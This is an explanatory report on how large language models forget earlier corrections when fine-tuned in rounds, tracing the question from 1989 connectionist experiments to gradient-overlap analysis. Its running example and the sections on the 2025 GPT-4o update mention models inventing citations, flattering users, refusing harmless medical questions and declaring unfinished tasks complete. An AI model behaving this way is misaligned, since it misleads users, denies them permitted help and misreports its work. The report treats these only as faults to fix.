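# Forgetting of earlier corrections when a neural network is fine-tuned in rounds

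## Fine-tuning in rounds and what a correction is

A neural network trained on one body of material and then on another often gets worse at the first. Researchers call the severe form of this loss catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, and have known of it since experiments on very small networks in 1989. It matters for large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, because developers keep training them to fix faults that users and testers find, and each new round of training may undo part of an earlier fix.

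This report uses one invented example throughout. A company's chat model makes up citations, giving plausible titles of papers nobody wrote when users ask for sources. The company trains the model to stop. Users then complain that it flatters them by praising weak essays and bad business plans, so the company trains it again, this time on examples of flattery. Some months later, people notice that it refuses harmless medical questions, such as what a normal resting pulse is, and the company trains it a third time. The question is how much of the first correction remains after the third.

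### What training changes

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), which in current models are billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models go on learning, defines the loss for next-token prediction as the average of −log P over a text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

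The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss on a small batch of examples, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times with new batches. Because L covers only the current batch, if a step taken on examples of flattery makes invented citations more likely, L does not reflect that.

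Pretraining is a series of gradient steps over an enormous collection of books, websites and papers. It produces a base model that can continue a text but, as Chen and colleagues note, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, starting from the pretrained weights. All three repairs in the example are fine-tuning.

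Developers do this later training in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts with the answers it should produce, and lowers the same next-token loss on those answers. For the citation problem, that might mean a few thousand requests for sources, each with an answer that cites a real paper or admits to having none. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the variant that appears most in the rest of this report. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals score them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal can come from a program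 that checks whether a cited paper exists, or from a user clicking thumbs-up.

These methods often run one after another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a form of reinforcement learning, with each stage starting from the model the previous stage produced. The final model carries the effects of every stage, so the researchers trained five different chains of stages to separate these effects. Likewise, if the company in the example tests for invented citations only at the end, it cannot know whether the second or third round undid the first, or whether the first ever worked.

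LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each large weight matrix, built as the product of two much thinner matrices. The addition is used to compute every answer, so a LoRA update can also damage earlier behaviour, though in fewer ways.

### Corrections and rounds

Here, a correction is a change in a model's behaviour that developers set out to produce by training after someone observed a failure. Teaching a model Finnish is not a correction, and neither is a politer tone that appears as a by-product of other training. Corrections can be very narrow. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) targets faults such as formatting a tool call incorrectly, repeating a step that has already failed, or declaring a task finished while a requirement is still open. The team used LoRA on a 120-billion-parameter model and deliberately kept the update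 small because, in its own runs, versions that moved further from the starting model scored worse on the benchmark.

A round is one fine-tuning run that starts from the weights the previous run left. In sequential fine-tuning, each round uses its own data and none from earlier rounds. Other writers use "round" more loosely. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers describe several rounds of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), but they readjusted the whole mix of data in each one. When they found too many emojis and apologies in early rounds, they filtered the data and changed its proportions. A company that worked this way would still have its examples for correcting citations in the mix when it began to correct flattery.

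Something close to the invented example happened in 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, gave responses with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant on an internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, reached ChatGPT's free users on 7 October, and on 29 October OpenAI replaced it with a version meant to be briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version gave answers about 12% shorter and made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. The length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on the harder variant fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

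The rise in errors may be forgetting, but Infobae reports no explanation from OpenAI, and the update had two aims, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to the loss. The update may not even have been a round in the sense used here. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that each update involves new post-training on a pretrained base model, with many small adjustments that staff test separately and then combine. A model that gets worse at something after an update has therefore not necessarily forgotten it, since the developers may have built the new version differently from the start.

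### What the later round is for

How a later round affects an earlier correction probably depends on what the later round is meant to do. Three situations are easy to confuse.

The later round may target a different failure, as when the company moves from fixing citations to fixing flattery. *RESCUE* (2026) tests something similar on a small scale. The researchers repaired five kinds of error on school mathematics problems, one at a time, in two models of about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on a kind they had already repaired never fell by more than 8 percentage points at a later stage. Each repair targeted a sparse circuit, a small part of the network, so the figure is a poor guide to what ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would do.

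A later round may instead teach an unrelated skill, such as when the company wants its chat model to sort incoming support tickets too. The model can then lose much of its earlier ability. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained language models on four customer-support tasks in sequence. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the score on recognising what a customer wanted fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end. With LoRA, the final score was 78.6.

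A later round may also conflict with the earlier correction. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of human preferences, one favouring harmless answers and the other helpful ones. They measured accuracy as the share of answer pairs on which the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model had, so 50% means no change. Training for harmlessness alone reduced accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 38.1%, which suggests that the two goals conflicted. After further training for helpfulness, accuracy on the harmlessness pairs fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, so most of the earlier gain remained.

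The company's third round does not fit neatly into any one of these. Refusing harmless medical questions is a separate failure from inventing citations, but a model that has just learned to refuse less may also become more likely to invent sources, in which case the third round would work against the first. The company has to rerun its citation tests to find out, because it can't tell from the names of the datasets.

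When a later round contradicts an earlier one, losing the earlier behavior is not always a failure. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model stops complying with a rule it used to follow, from alignment conflict, in which two rules that are both in force are incompatible. If the company had earlier trained its model to refuse every medical question, the third round would be meant to undo that training, and a measured drop in medical refusals would be the intended result. The drop would be a defect only for requests that the model should still refuse.

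Most published evidence on forgetting concerns unrelated skills. The standard tests for language models that learn in sequence are strings of separate tasks. Chen and colleagues list one with 15 text-classification tasks and another with eight tasks that span code, mathematics and several languages. Corrections like the company's belong to continual alignment, which they call the most under-studied of the three stages of training they survey. They found no dedicated benchmark for it that includes conflicting norms. Much of what people believe about losing corrections is therefore extrapolated from models that lost a classification task. The ability to sort support tickets is rather different from a habit of admitting ignorance, and a model may not lose the two at the same rate.

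### Why developers work in rounds

An alternative is joint training, which mixes the data of all rounds together. Each batch then contains citation, flattery and medical examples, so a step that improved one at the expense of another would raise part of the same loss. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network that forgets the first of two tasks when it learns them in turn can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting does not come from a lack of capacity. Replay is a compromise in which developers mix some data from earlier rounds into a later one.

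A model can lose a correction even in joint training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In that account, the model lost the restraint because the balance of rewards shifted, not because a later round overwrote it.

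The same episode shows why corrections arrive one at a time. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked flattery. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the company released it. Developers cannot address a failure in the original training data if it appears only in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such repairs across successive ChatGPT models in the first half of 2026: fewer needless caveats on 3 March, fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers on 16 March, and fewer overlong and bullet-heavy replies on 28 May. The notes do not disclose whether any of these was a round of fine-tuning on existing weights.

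Cost is the other reason. Chen and colleagues argue that re-running the whole alignment process becomes impractical when newly discovered failures need targeted corrections. Bhandari and colleagues add that developers collect preference data for different goals under different procedures, which makes it attractive to add a goal to an existing model. Privacy rules may also prevent a company from keeping the old data. However, van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to retrain from scratch periodically despite the expense. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same habit in pretraining, where developers typically start again when new data becomes available. Repeating a pretraining run costs far more than repeating a fine-tuning run, and the company in the example would only have to repeat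 the fine-tuning.

Some developers do this. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for maintaining small language models in use, adds each new failure to the dataset and retrains from the base model, never from an earlier fine-tuned version. All the changes from fine-tuning therefore come from the current dataset, and an engineer can reverse a bad update by going back to the previous dataset. The customer-support researchers also recommend, where feasible, retraining on several tasks together or adding a separate specialist model instead of fine-tuning sequentially.

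Developers of larger models still train in successive stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained through stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general conversation, and warns that optimising for distinct objectives in turn can cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities". To counter this, its developers added a last stage that trains the final model to match saved copies from earlier stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that carefully ordering the stages reduced forgetting substantially compared with an arbitrary order, but that scores on different benchmarks still drifted as the number of training environments grew. Its developers added a stage of the same kind.

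## The discovery of catastrophic interference, 1989 to 1999

Psychologists were the first to describe the kind of loss that the developers of GLM-5 now train against. In the 1980s many of them built small neural networks, called connectionist networks, to model human learning and memory. They trained the networks with backpropagation, which calculates the gradient layer by layer from the output backward and is still used to train language models. The networks could give sensible answers to inputs that were not in their training data, and they worked fairly well even when part of an input was missing. But researchers almost always trained them on all the material at once, shuffled together, and people rarely learn that way. A child who has learned to add one to a number can learn to add two without having to relearn how to add one.

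In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiments that gave catastrophic interference its name. Other researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning in neural networks, but McCloskey and Cohen thought their colleagues had treated the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid.

### Ones, then twos

McCloskey and Cohen's network did simple arithmetic with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each unit held a number between 0 and 1, called its activation. Every input unit was connected to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to every output unit. Each connection had its own weight, and the network had about 2,700 adjustable numbers in total. To enter 1 + 3, the researchers switched on three neighbouring units out of 12 for the 1 and three out of another 12 for the 3, and used the last four units to mark the operation. The network gave its answer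 in the same code, with 12 output units for the tens column and 12 for the final digit. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the code for the right number than to any other.

When the researchers drew problems at random from the full set of additions, the network learned them all. They then taught it in stages, starting with the 17 sums that contain a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). After about 35 passes through these sums, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. When the network next trained on the 17 sums that contain a two, its accuracy on the first set collapsed almost at once.

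Accounts differ on how quickly accuracy on the ones problems fell. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), which drew on the original paper while it was still in press, reports 57% accuracy on the ones after one pass through the twos and 30% after two. *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) repeats those figures. In another common account, accuracy fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. If a trial is one pass through the set, these figures could all lie on the same curve, and results from Hetherington and Seidenberg's own copy of the network suggest that they do. Averaged over five runs, it answered 8.6 of 16 ones problems correctly after one pass through the twos (54%) and 2.8 after five (18%).

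The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belonged to both of McCloskey and Cohen's sets. The network got worse even on these sums during the first trials on the twos, although it was practising them at the time. Large steps may explain part of that early damage. McCloskey and Cohen considered their step size of 0.25 cautious, but Hetherington and Seidenberg point out that a standard handbook's rule would have given about 0.036. But step size cannot be the only cause, since McCloskey and Cohen varied it and still found severe interference.

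The ones and the twos do not contradict each other, so the experiment is a reasonable miniature of the company's first two rounds.

### Word lists

McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had taught volunteers a list of pairs, each made up of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". The volunteers then learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first list faded gradually as they practised the second.

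In the network's version of the task, an extra input indicated which list to answer from, so the network could in principle keep both lists, and it did when it trained on them together. When it trained on one list and then the other, it scored almost zero on the first. People given the same amount of practice on the second list could still recall about half of the first. Given a syllable and the signal for the first list, the network tended to produce the adjective from the second.

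This is harder than the sums because the same syllable now needs two different answers, and only the context distinguishes them. Some corrections have the same form, as when a model should refuse a request in one setting and answer it in another, though the wording is nearly the same.

McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies:

- changing the number of hidden units
- changing the step size
- training on the first list well beyond the point of mastery
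- freezing some of the weights
- using targets of 0 and 1 in place of 0.1 and 0.9

None of these reduced the interference to an acceptable level. The failure of extra practice is perhaps the most surprising, since practice protects human memory. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, described the same failure, in which a network trained 1,000 times on an association loses it as quickly as one trained 100 times. If that held for large language models, the company could not protect its citation fix by running the first round longer.

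Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has seen an item before. His networks learned to reproduce each item as output, and an item counted as familiar if the output closely matched the input. When the networks studied items in sequence, as volunteers do in recognition experiments, they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A single learning trial on a new item caused a significant loss in both small and large networks, and the output was often a blend of the old item and the new one. Adding hidden units did not help. A larger network retained items better when it learned them in groups than when it learned them one at a time, but the loss was still large.

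Ratcliff found a second problem, separate from forgetting. With more study, his networks often got worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people usually get better. A network that learns to copy its input well enough will copy anything, so it also classifies new items as familiar.

Hetherington and Seidenberg noted that comparing networks with people is fairer in recognition experiments than in arithmetic. Volunteers in a recognition experiment see unrelated items in strict sequence, with little time to rehearse, yet they remember far more than the networks did.

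### One set of weights

French traced the problem to the way these networks store what they learn. He contrasted them with a look-up table, which has a separate entry for every item, so adding one doesn't change the others. But a table has no answer for an item it does not contain. A network spreads each item over many hidden units and weights that other items also use. This sharing lets it answer new cases by their resemblance to old ones, but it also means that changing the weights for one item changes the answers to others.

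In McCloskey and Cohen's code for the digits, neighbouring digits share two of their three active units, so 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share five of their six active digit units. Both sums use largely the same weights, but they need different answers.

French measured how much two items share the hidden layer by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over all the units. If one item produces activations of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), their activation overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.3. He proposed that interference between two items grows in proportion to this overlap. When it is zero, the items use different hidden units, and learning one does not disturb the other.

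He then tested the idea by reducing the overlap with a technique he called activation sharpening. For each item, it slightly increases the activation of the most active hidden units and decreases that of the rest, so that the item comes to depend on a few strongly active units. Backpropagation makes only small changes to weights attached to nearly inactive units, so learning a sharpened item leaves most of the weights almost unchanged.

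The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. After it learned 11 associations and then a new one, French counted the training cycles it took to relearn one of the original 11. Over 20 runs, the ordinary network took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit per item cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. With three units the average rose to 175, and with four or five sharpening gave no benefit. Activation overlap broadly followed the same pattern, which supports French's diagnosis, but the network was far too small to show how well the technique would work elsewhere. He later found it ineffective for large sets of items, because so few units per item allow too few distinct combinations.

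Murre used the same diagnosis to explain why extra hidden units had not helped. In an ordinary network, each item activates about half of the hidden layer, and items in successive lists activate almost random sets of units. Two items therefore share about a quarter of the layer on average, or about one unit in a layer of five and five units in a layer of 20. Murre's analysis of Ratcliff's simulations showed that two shared active units can be enough to erase the earlier item almost completely, so a bigger layer makes a damaging overlap more likely. Murre compared layers of five and 20 units and found slightly worse recall in the larger one. Hetherington and Seidenberg had likewise seen little difference between 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. All of these networks started from random weights, so the results do not show whether large pretrained models forget less.

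French thought a network that forgot less would inevitably generalise less, because both forgetting and generalisation come from spreading items widely across the network. But in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, his account of a workshop on the problem, he reported simulations by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky in which some techniques, including sharpening, reduced interference without harming generalisation. Techniques that restricted each hidden unit in advance to a narrow range of inputs did harm generalisation.

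### Stability and plasticity

Any memory system has to take in new material without losing what it already holds, and catastrophic interference is an extreme case of this problem. *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) traces one name for the problem, the sensitivity–stability dilemma, to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. The common name now, the stability–plasticity dilemma, comes from Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. A look-up table is perfectly stable but cannot generalise, while an ordinary network trained by backpropagation is highly plastic but unstable.

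In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the brain has two memory systems so that one of them can learn slowly. The hippocampus picks up new facts quickly, then trains the neocortex on them very gradually, so that the neocortex does not lose what it has already learned. French accepted the division but argued that a network can still forget old material completely, however gradually new material arrives, unless training mixes old and new material.

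The difficulty is that the old material may be gone. French gave the example of his grandfather's kitchen table, which he had not seen for 20 years and still remembered clearly, although he had seen thousands of other tables since. His solution was a network in two halves, one for new learning and one for storage, and it relied on a technique that Anthony Robins had published in 1995:

1. Feed random inputs into the storage half and record what it produces. Robins called each random input, together with its output, a pseudopattern.
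2. Train the other half on the new item and the pseudopatterns together, until it has learned them all.
3. Copy the resulting weights into the storage half, and start again with the next item.

The inputs in pseudopatterns are meaningless, but the network's outputs for them approximately reflect what it has learned. French reported that a network with this design forgot gradually, while an ordinary network forgot catastrophically. The last training stage of GLM-5 is similar in that it also uses an older network's outputs as training targets to limit forgetting in a newer one. A company that had deleted its citation data but kept the model from the first round could try the same thing.

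### Lost, or only out of reach

A network that gets an old item wrong may still retain some of what it learned about it. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested this by measuring savings, which Hermann Ebbinghaus had introduced in the 1880s to study human memory. Savings are the reduction in training needed to relearn lost material, compared with learning it the first time. If the savings are large, much of the original learning must still be there.

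They trained the arithmetic network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of ones and threes. If training on the twos had erased the ones, the network should have relearned the ones no faster than it learned the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that had seen neither set before learned both equally easily, so the advantage came from the earlier training.

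However, the speed of that recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the network had retained the ones. During the first five passes, when accuracy on the ones rose quickly, the network did about as well on the threes. Most of the early improvement therefore probably came from what it had learned about addition in general, and what it had retained about the ones in particular showed only in the longer comparison.

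Hetherington and Seidenberg's second example is closer to a targeted repair. A model of reading aloud had trained for 250 passes on 2,897 one-syllable words and could pronounce "tint". They then trained it 20 times on "pint", which is spelled with the same ending but has a different vowel sound, and its error on "tint" rose. Two more trials on "tint" brought the error below its level before the training on "pint".

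They concluded that catastrophic interference depended on an unrealistic training scheme, since children start on the twos before they finish the ones, and their practice sheets mix old problems with new. In a third simulation they introduced the twos, threes, fours and fives in overlapping stages while gradually withdrawing the ones. The network then made 35 passes without any ones, training 2,730 times on other problems, and still got 91% of the ones right.

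Murre doubted that this result would generalise. He trained a network to reproduce ten random patterns of eight numbers each. When it learned them one at a time, its recall ended up worse than that of an untrained network. Overlapping stages, in which each new pattern came with the few most recent ones, did hardly better than learning the patterns in two separate blocks. Training each new pattern with three or four drawn at random from all the earlier ones did work, with the same total amount of rehearsal. For the company, this suggests that a third round with replay should include examples from the citation round as well as the flattery round.

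Savings soon became a standard measure. *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory* (Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham, 1993) applied the same logic to an expanded version of Ratcliff's task, measuring interference by the number of training passes required. But later work also found deeper losses, in which the old material was slow to come back. Even French's small network needed hundreds of cycles to relearn an old association after learning one new one.

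The distinction determines how much retraining the company needs to do. If most of the citation fix is still present in the weights, a few hundred of the old examples may restore it, but if the fix is gone, the company will need to repeat the whole first round. In either case, users will get invented papers until the model is retrained.

### Networks that had already learned something

The arithmetic and word-list networks all started from random weights, so they had learned nothing before the first set of items. People have already learned a great deal before they study a list, as have language models before developers fine-tune them. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a large random sample of items from a domain with strong internal structure, such as English words. When they then gave it the sequential task with new items of the same kind, catastrophic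 interference almost disappeared.

There are two explanations for why pretraining reduces interference. The first is that a sample from a regular domain teaches the network the regularities, so new items resemble those it has already learned and it needs to change little to fit them. The second, which Hetherington gave at the workshop, is that earlier training makes the network encode new items with less overlap than an untrained network would. Both may be true, since a network can use what items have in common while keeping their distinguishing features separate. Other researchers had reached similar conclusions without pretraining. Murre cites two studies that found much less interference when the items were numerous and structured, as words are.

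This early result bears most directly on language models, which have been trained on an enormous amount of structured text before any correction begins. It is also the best reason to doubt that the forgetting of the ones addition facts predicts what will happen to a citation fix, though it has two limits.

The new items in McRae and Hetherington's task fitted the structure the network had already learned, but a correction may not. Pretraining probably encourages a model to invent citations, because in ordinary text a request for sources is usually followed by a list of them. Training the model to admit that it has no sources works against that pattern. Even in a well-structured network, interference can be catastrophic when the network quickly learns something that contradicts what it learned earlier.

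According to the account of the workshop, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, or how quickly a network relearns old items when it trains on them again. A pretrained model could do very well on that measure even if its answers were wrong before any retraining.

The early experiments also tested the network on the same few items it had trained on, for example by checking whether it still gave 6 for 1 + 5. A correction has to hold for questions that were never in the training data, and it can fail on only some of them. After the flattery round, the company's model might still respond that it has no source when asked about medieval history but go back to inventing papers when asked about chemistry.

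## How a later update changes an earlier answer

French attributed interference to items sharing hidden units. In a language model, nearly every answer depends on nearly every weight, so knowing that two examples share weights is not enough to predict how training on one affects the other. Their gradients are more informative because they give the direction and rough size of that effect.

### Gradient overlap

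Suppose the company has finished its citation round and now takes a single gradient step on a flattery example, i. An old citation example, j, has its own loss, L_j. Write g_i and g_j for the gradients of the two losses. The step moves the weights by −η g_i, and if the step is small, calculus gives its effect on the citation example:

change in L_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies each weight's entries in the two gradients and adds up the products. This number is the overlap between the two examples. The step against flattery lowers the loss on the citation example if the overlap is positive, leaves it roughly unchanged if the overlap is zero, and raises it if the overlap is negative, which may make invented papers more likely. An example's overlap with itself is a sum of squares and so never negative, which is why a small step reduces the loss on the example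 it trains on.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested the rule in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) on five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They split sets of exam questions by whether a model answered them correctly, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. Among the correct answers whose overlap with the training questions was negative, they compared the most negative third to the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the answers in the most negative third and 0.9% of those in the third closest to zero.

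Most of the other comparisons showed a similar gap. On medical questions, however, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model forgot 12.6% and 11.1% of the answers in the two groups, so overlap barely predicted which answers it would forget.

Between about half and three-quarters of the individual weights usually contributed a negative product to the overlap, and the rest contributed a positive one. For the larger Qwen model on MMLU, the positive products added up to 710 and the negative ones to −1,242, for a total of −532. So even an update that does harm overall moves a large share of the weights in a direction that helps the old answers.

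### How fixing an exam question flipped another answer

The loss is only a summary of how well the model does. Its actual answer depends on its logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, work out the same rule for logits. If f(x) is the list of logits for an input x, one gradient step on x_i changes the logits for x_j by

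Δf(x_j) ≈ −η Θ(x_j, x_i) ∇_f L_i

Here ∇_f L_i gives how the loss on x_i would change with each of that example's logits. Θ is called a kernel. It is a table with a row for every logit of x_j and a column for every logit of x_i, and each entry is the inner product of those two logits' gradients with respect to the weights. Putting x_i in place of x_j gives the change on the training example itself, and combining the two formulas removes the step size and the loss:

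Δf(x_j) ≈ Θ(x_j, x_i) Θ(x_i, x_i)⁻¹ Δf(x_i)

So changing the logits on the training example also changes the logits on the other example, in proportions set by the kernel. A correction that needs large logit changes will tend to cause large changes on other examples too.

Jin and Ren give an example from FLAN-T5, a language model from Google. A public relations exam question asked which of four options was not a type of research used for evaluation, and the model wrongly chose "Media Release". The researchers trained it until it chose "Behavior study". Before this training, the model had correctly answered an unrelated question by saying that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates. Afterwards, it answered that they were not.

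The logits for the first token of each answer show how this happened:

| Token | Exam question, before | Exam question, after | Weight-loss pair, before | Weight-loss pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | −6.05 | −9.43 | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| "Duplicates" | −6.24 | −10.02 | −2.23 | −2.63 |

Neither word was a plausible answer to the exam question, so their logits could fall a long way there without changing the answer. Roughly a tenth of each fall carried over to the weight-loss pair. "Duplicates" had been ahead by 0.07 on that pair, but it fell slightly further than "not" and ended up 0.07 behind. A person comparing the two questions would have had no reason to expect this. The original lead was also very narrow, and if it had been 0.5, the same update would not have changed the answer.

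The formula explains a case like this much better than it predicts new ones. The full kernel needs a separate gradient calculation for every logit at every position in the answer, which is far too much computation for a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. Jin and Ren therefore tried a simplified kernel that a second model learned from examples of past forgetting. Their baseline ignored the correction and flagged the answers that other corrections had damaged most often. They compared the two methods by F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the simplified kernel scored slightly higher than the baseline on the BART0 model, at 57.2 against 55.8 out of 100, but lower on FLAN-T5, at 40.9 against 48.4.

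### Two corrections and two weights

A made-up example small enough to check by hand shows why order matters. The model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is therefore the input itself, so the overlap between the gradients for two inputs is the inner product of those inputs.

Correction A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Correction B has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1. The inner product of the inputs is 0.6. Training starts with all weights at zero and makes the smallest weight change that fits each correction exactly.

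1. Fitting A moves the weights to (1, 0), and A's output is 1.
2. B's output is now 0.6 and has to fall by 1.6. The smallest change that achieves this is −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (−0.96, −1.28).
3. The weights are now (0.04, −1.28). B's output is −1, as intended, and A's output has dropped from 1 to 0.04.

The kernel formula gives the same result, since 0.6 of B's change of −1.6 carries over to A. If the overlap had been 0.1, A's output would have ended at 0.89. Less of B's change would have carried over to A, and B would have needed a smaller change because fitting A would not have pushed B's output so far from its target.

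The targets matter as much as the overlap. If B's target had been 1, the update on B would have raised B's output from 0.6 to 1 and A's output to 1.24. That would have moved A's output past its exact target, in the same direction as A's own correction. If the company only cares that A's output is well above zero, the update on B would have done no harm.

The model loses A even though it has the capacity to fit both A and B. Weights of (1, −2) give exactly 1 for A and −1 for B, and joint training would find them. Sequential training can also approach them if it keeps alternating between A and B. A's output is then 0.04 after B's first turn, 0.65 after its second and 0.88 after its third. Each time, the shortfall from 1 is multiplied by 0.36, the square of the overlap. B's later turns lower A's output less because retraining on A undoes only part of what the model learned from B.

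### Many later corrections

A company that keeps its model in use for years may make hundreds of corrections. The same kind of model can show what happens to A, with d weights instead of two. Suppose N corrections follow A, their inputs all have length 1 and point in random directions, and their targets average zero. Each one replaces whatever the weights held along its own direction. A random direction captures on average 1/d of what the weights hold along A's direction, and the replacement averages zero. So the expected share of A that remains is

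(1 − 1/d)^N ≈ e^(−N/d)

After 1,000 later corrections, A keeps on average 37% of its output if d is 1,000, and 90% if d is 10,000.

Individual sequences can differ considerably from these averages. If each later target is 1 or −1 at random, the standard deviation of A's final output is about √(1 − e^(−N/d)). That is 0.80 for the smaller model, so although A keeps 37% on average, its output would have the wrong sign in about a third of sequences. For the larger model it is 0.31, and A's output would almost never change sign.

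Current language models have billions of weights. With d at a billion, 1,000 random corrections would remove about a millionth of A, which is negligible. But corrections to a real model do not point in random directions. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. Su and Zhang nudged the trainable weights of language models and measured how far each nudge moved the model's preference for a correct fact over the wrong alternatives. Nudges along the gradients of the facts themselves had clear effects, while the effects of random nudges were smaller than the rounding noise in the calculation. Training moves weights along gradients, so it mostly uses the few directions that matter for answers. Jin and Ren's forecasting method and some earlier continual-learning methods also assume that gradients lie in a space with far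 fewer dimensions than the model has weights.

The company's corrections all arrive as chats and use the same vocabulary, and the preferred answers probably share phrases such as "I don't have" or "I'm not sure". The corrections' targets also need not average zero. Training against invented citations and training against flattery may both make the model more hesitant, while training against needless medical refusals makes it less hesitant. But the overlap between rounds can be small, and researchers who measured gradients in sequential DPO found them close to perpendicular. The d in the formula is best read as the number of directions the corrections actually use, and nobody has a reliable figure for that in a frontier model.

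### Worst cases in linear regression

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) dropped the convenient assumption that the directions are random and asked how bad forgetting can get. They studied linear models that learn a sequence of tasks, each with its own examples, and that have more weights than any one task needs. They assumed that a single set of weights, of limited size, fits every task. They measured forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

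The solutions to each task form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. Gradient descent that runs until it fits the current task moves the weights straight to the nearest point on that task's surface, which is the smallest-change rule from the two-weight example. The weights that fit every task lie where all the surfaces meet, and no round of training moves the model further from that intersection.

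Forgetting can still be almost total even when one set of weights solves every task perfectly. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task closely resembles the one before, so each round moves the weights only slightly closer to a solution for all the tasks. The small differences add up, and the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. After one pass through k tasks, forgetting is within a constant multiple of 1/√k of its maximum, so a longer sequence can be worse than a short one.

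For two tasks, Evron and colleagues show that the model is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the tasks is either 0 or 90 degrees. After a single pass, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, whereas in the two-weight example a larger overlap always does more damage to A. The results differ because Evron and colleagues limit the size of the shared solution. This limit excludes cases where two nearly identical inputs have opposite targets, since only very large weights can fit both. Developers cannot exclude such cases, because corrections that depend on context, like McCloskey and Cohen's word lists, can take this form.

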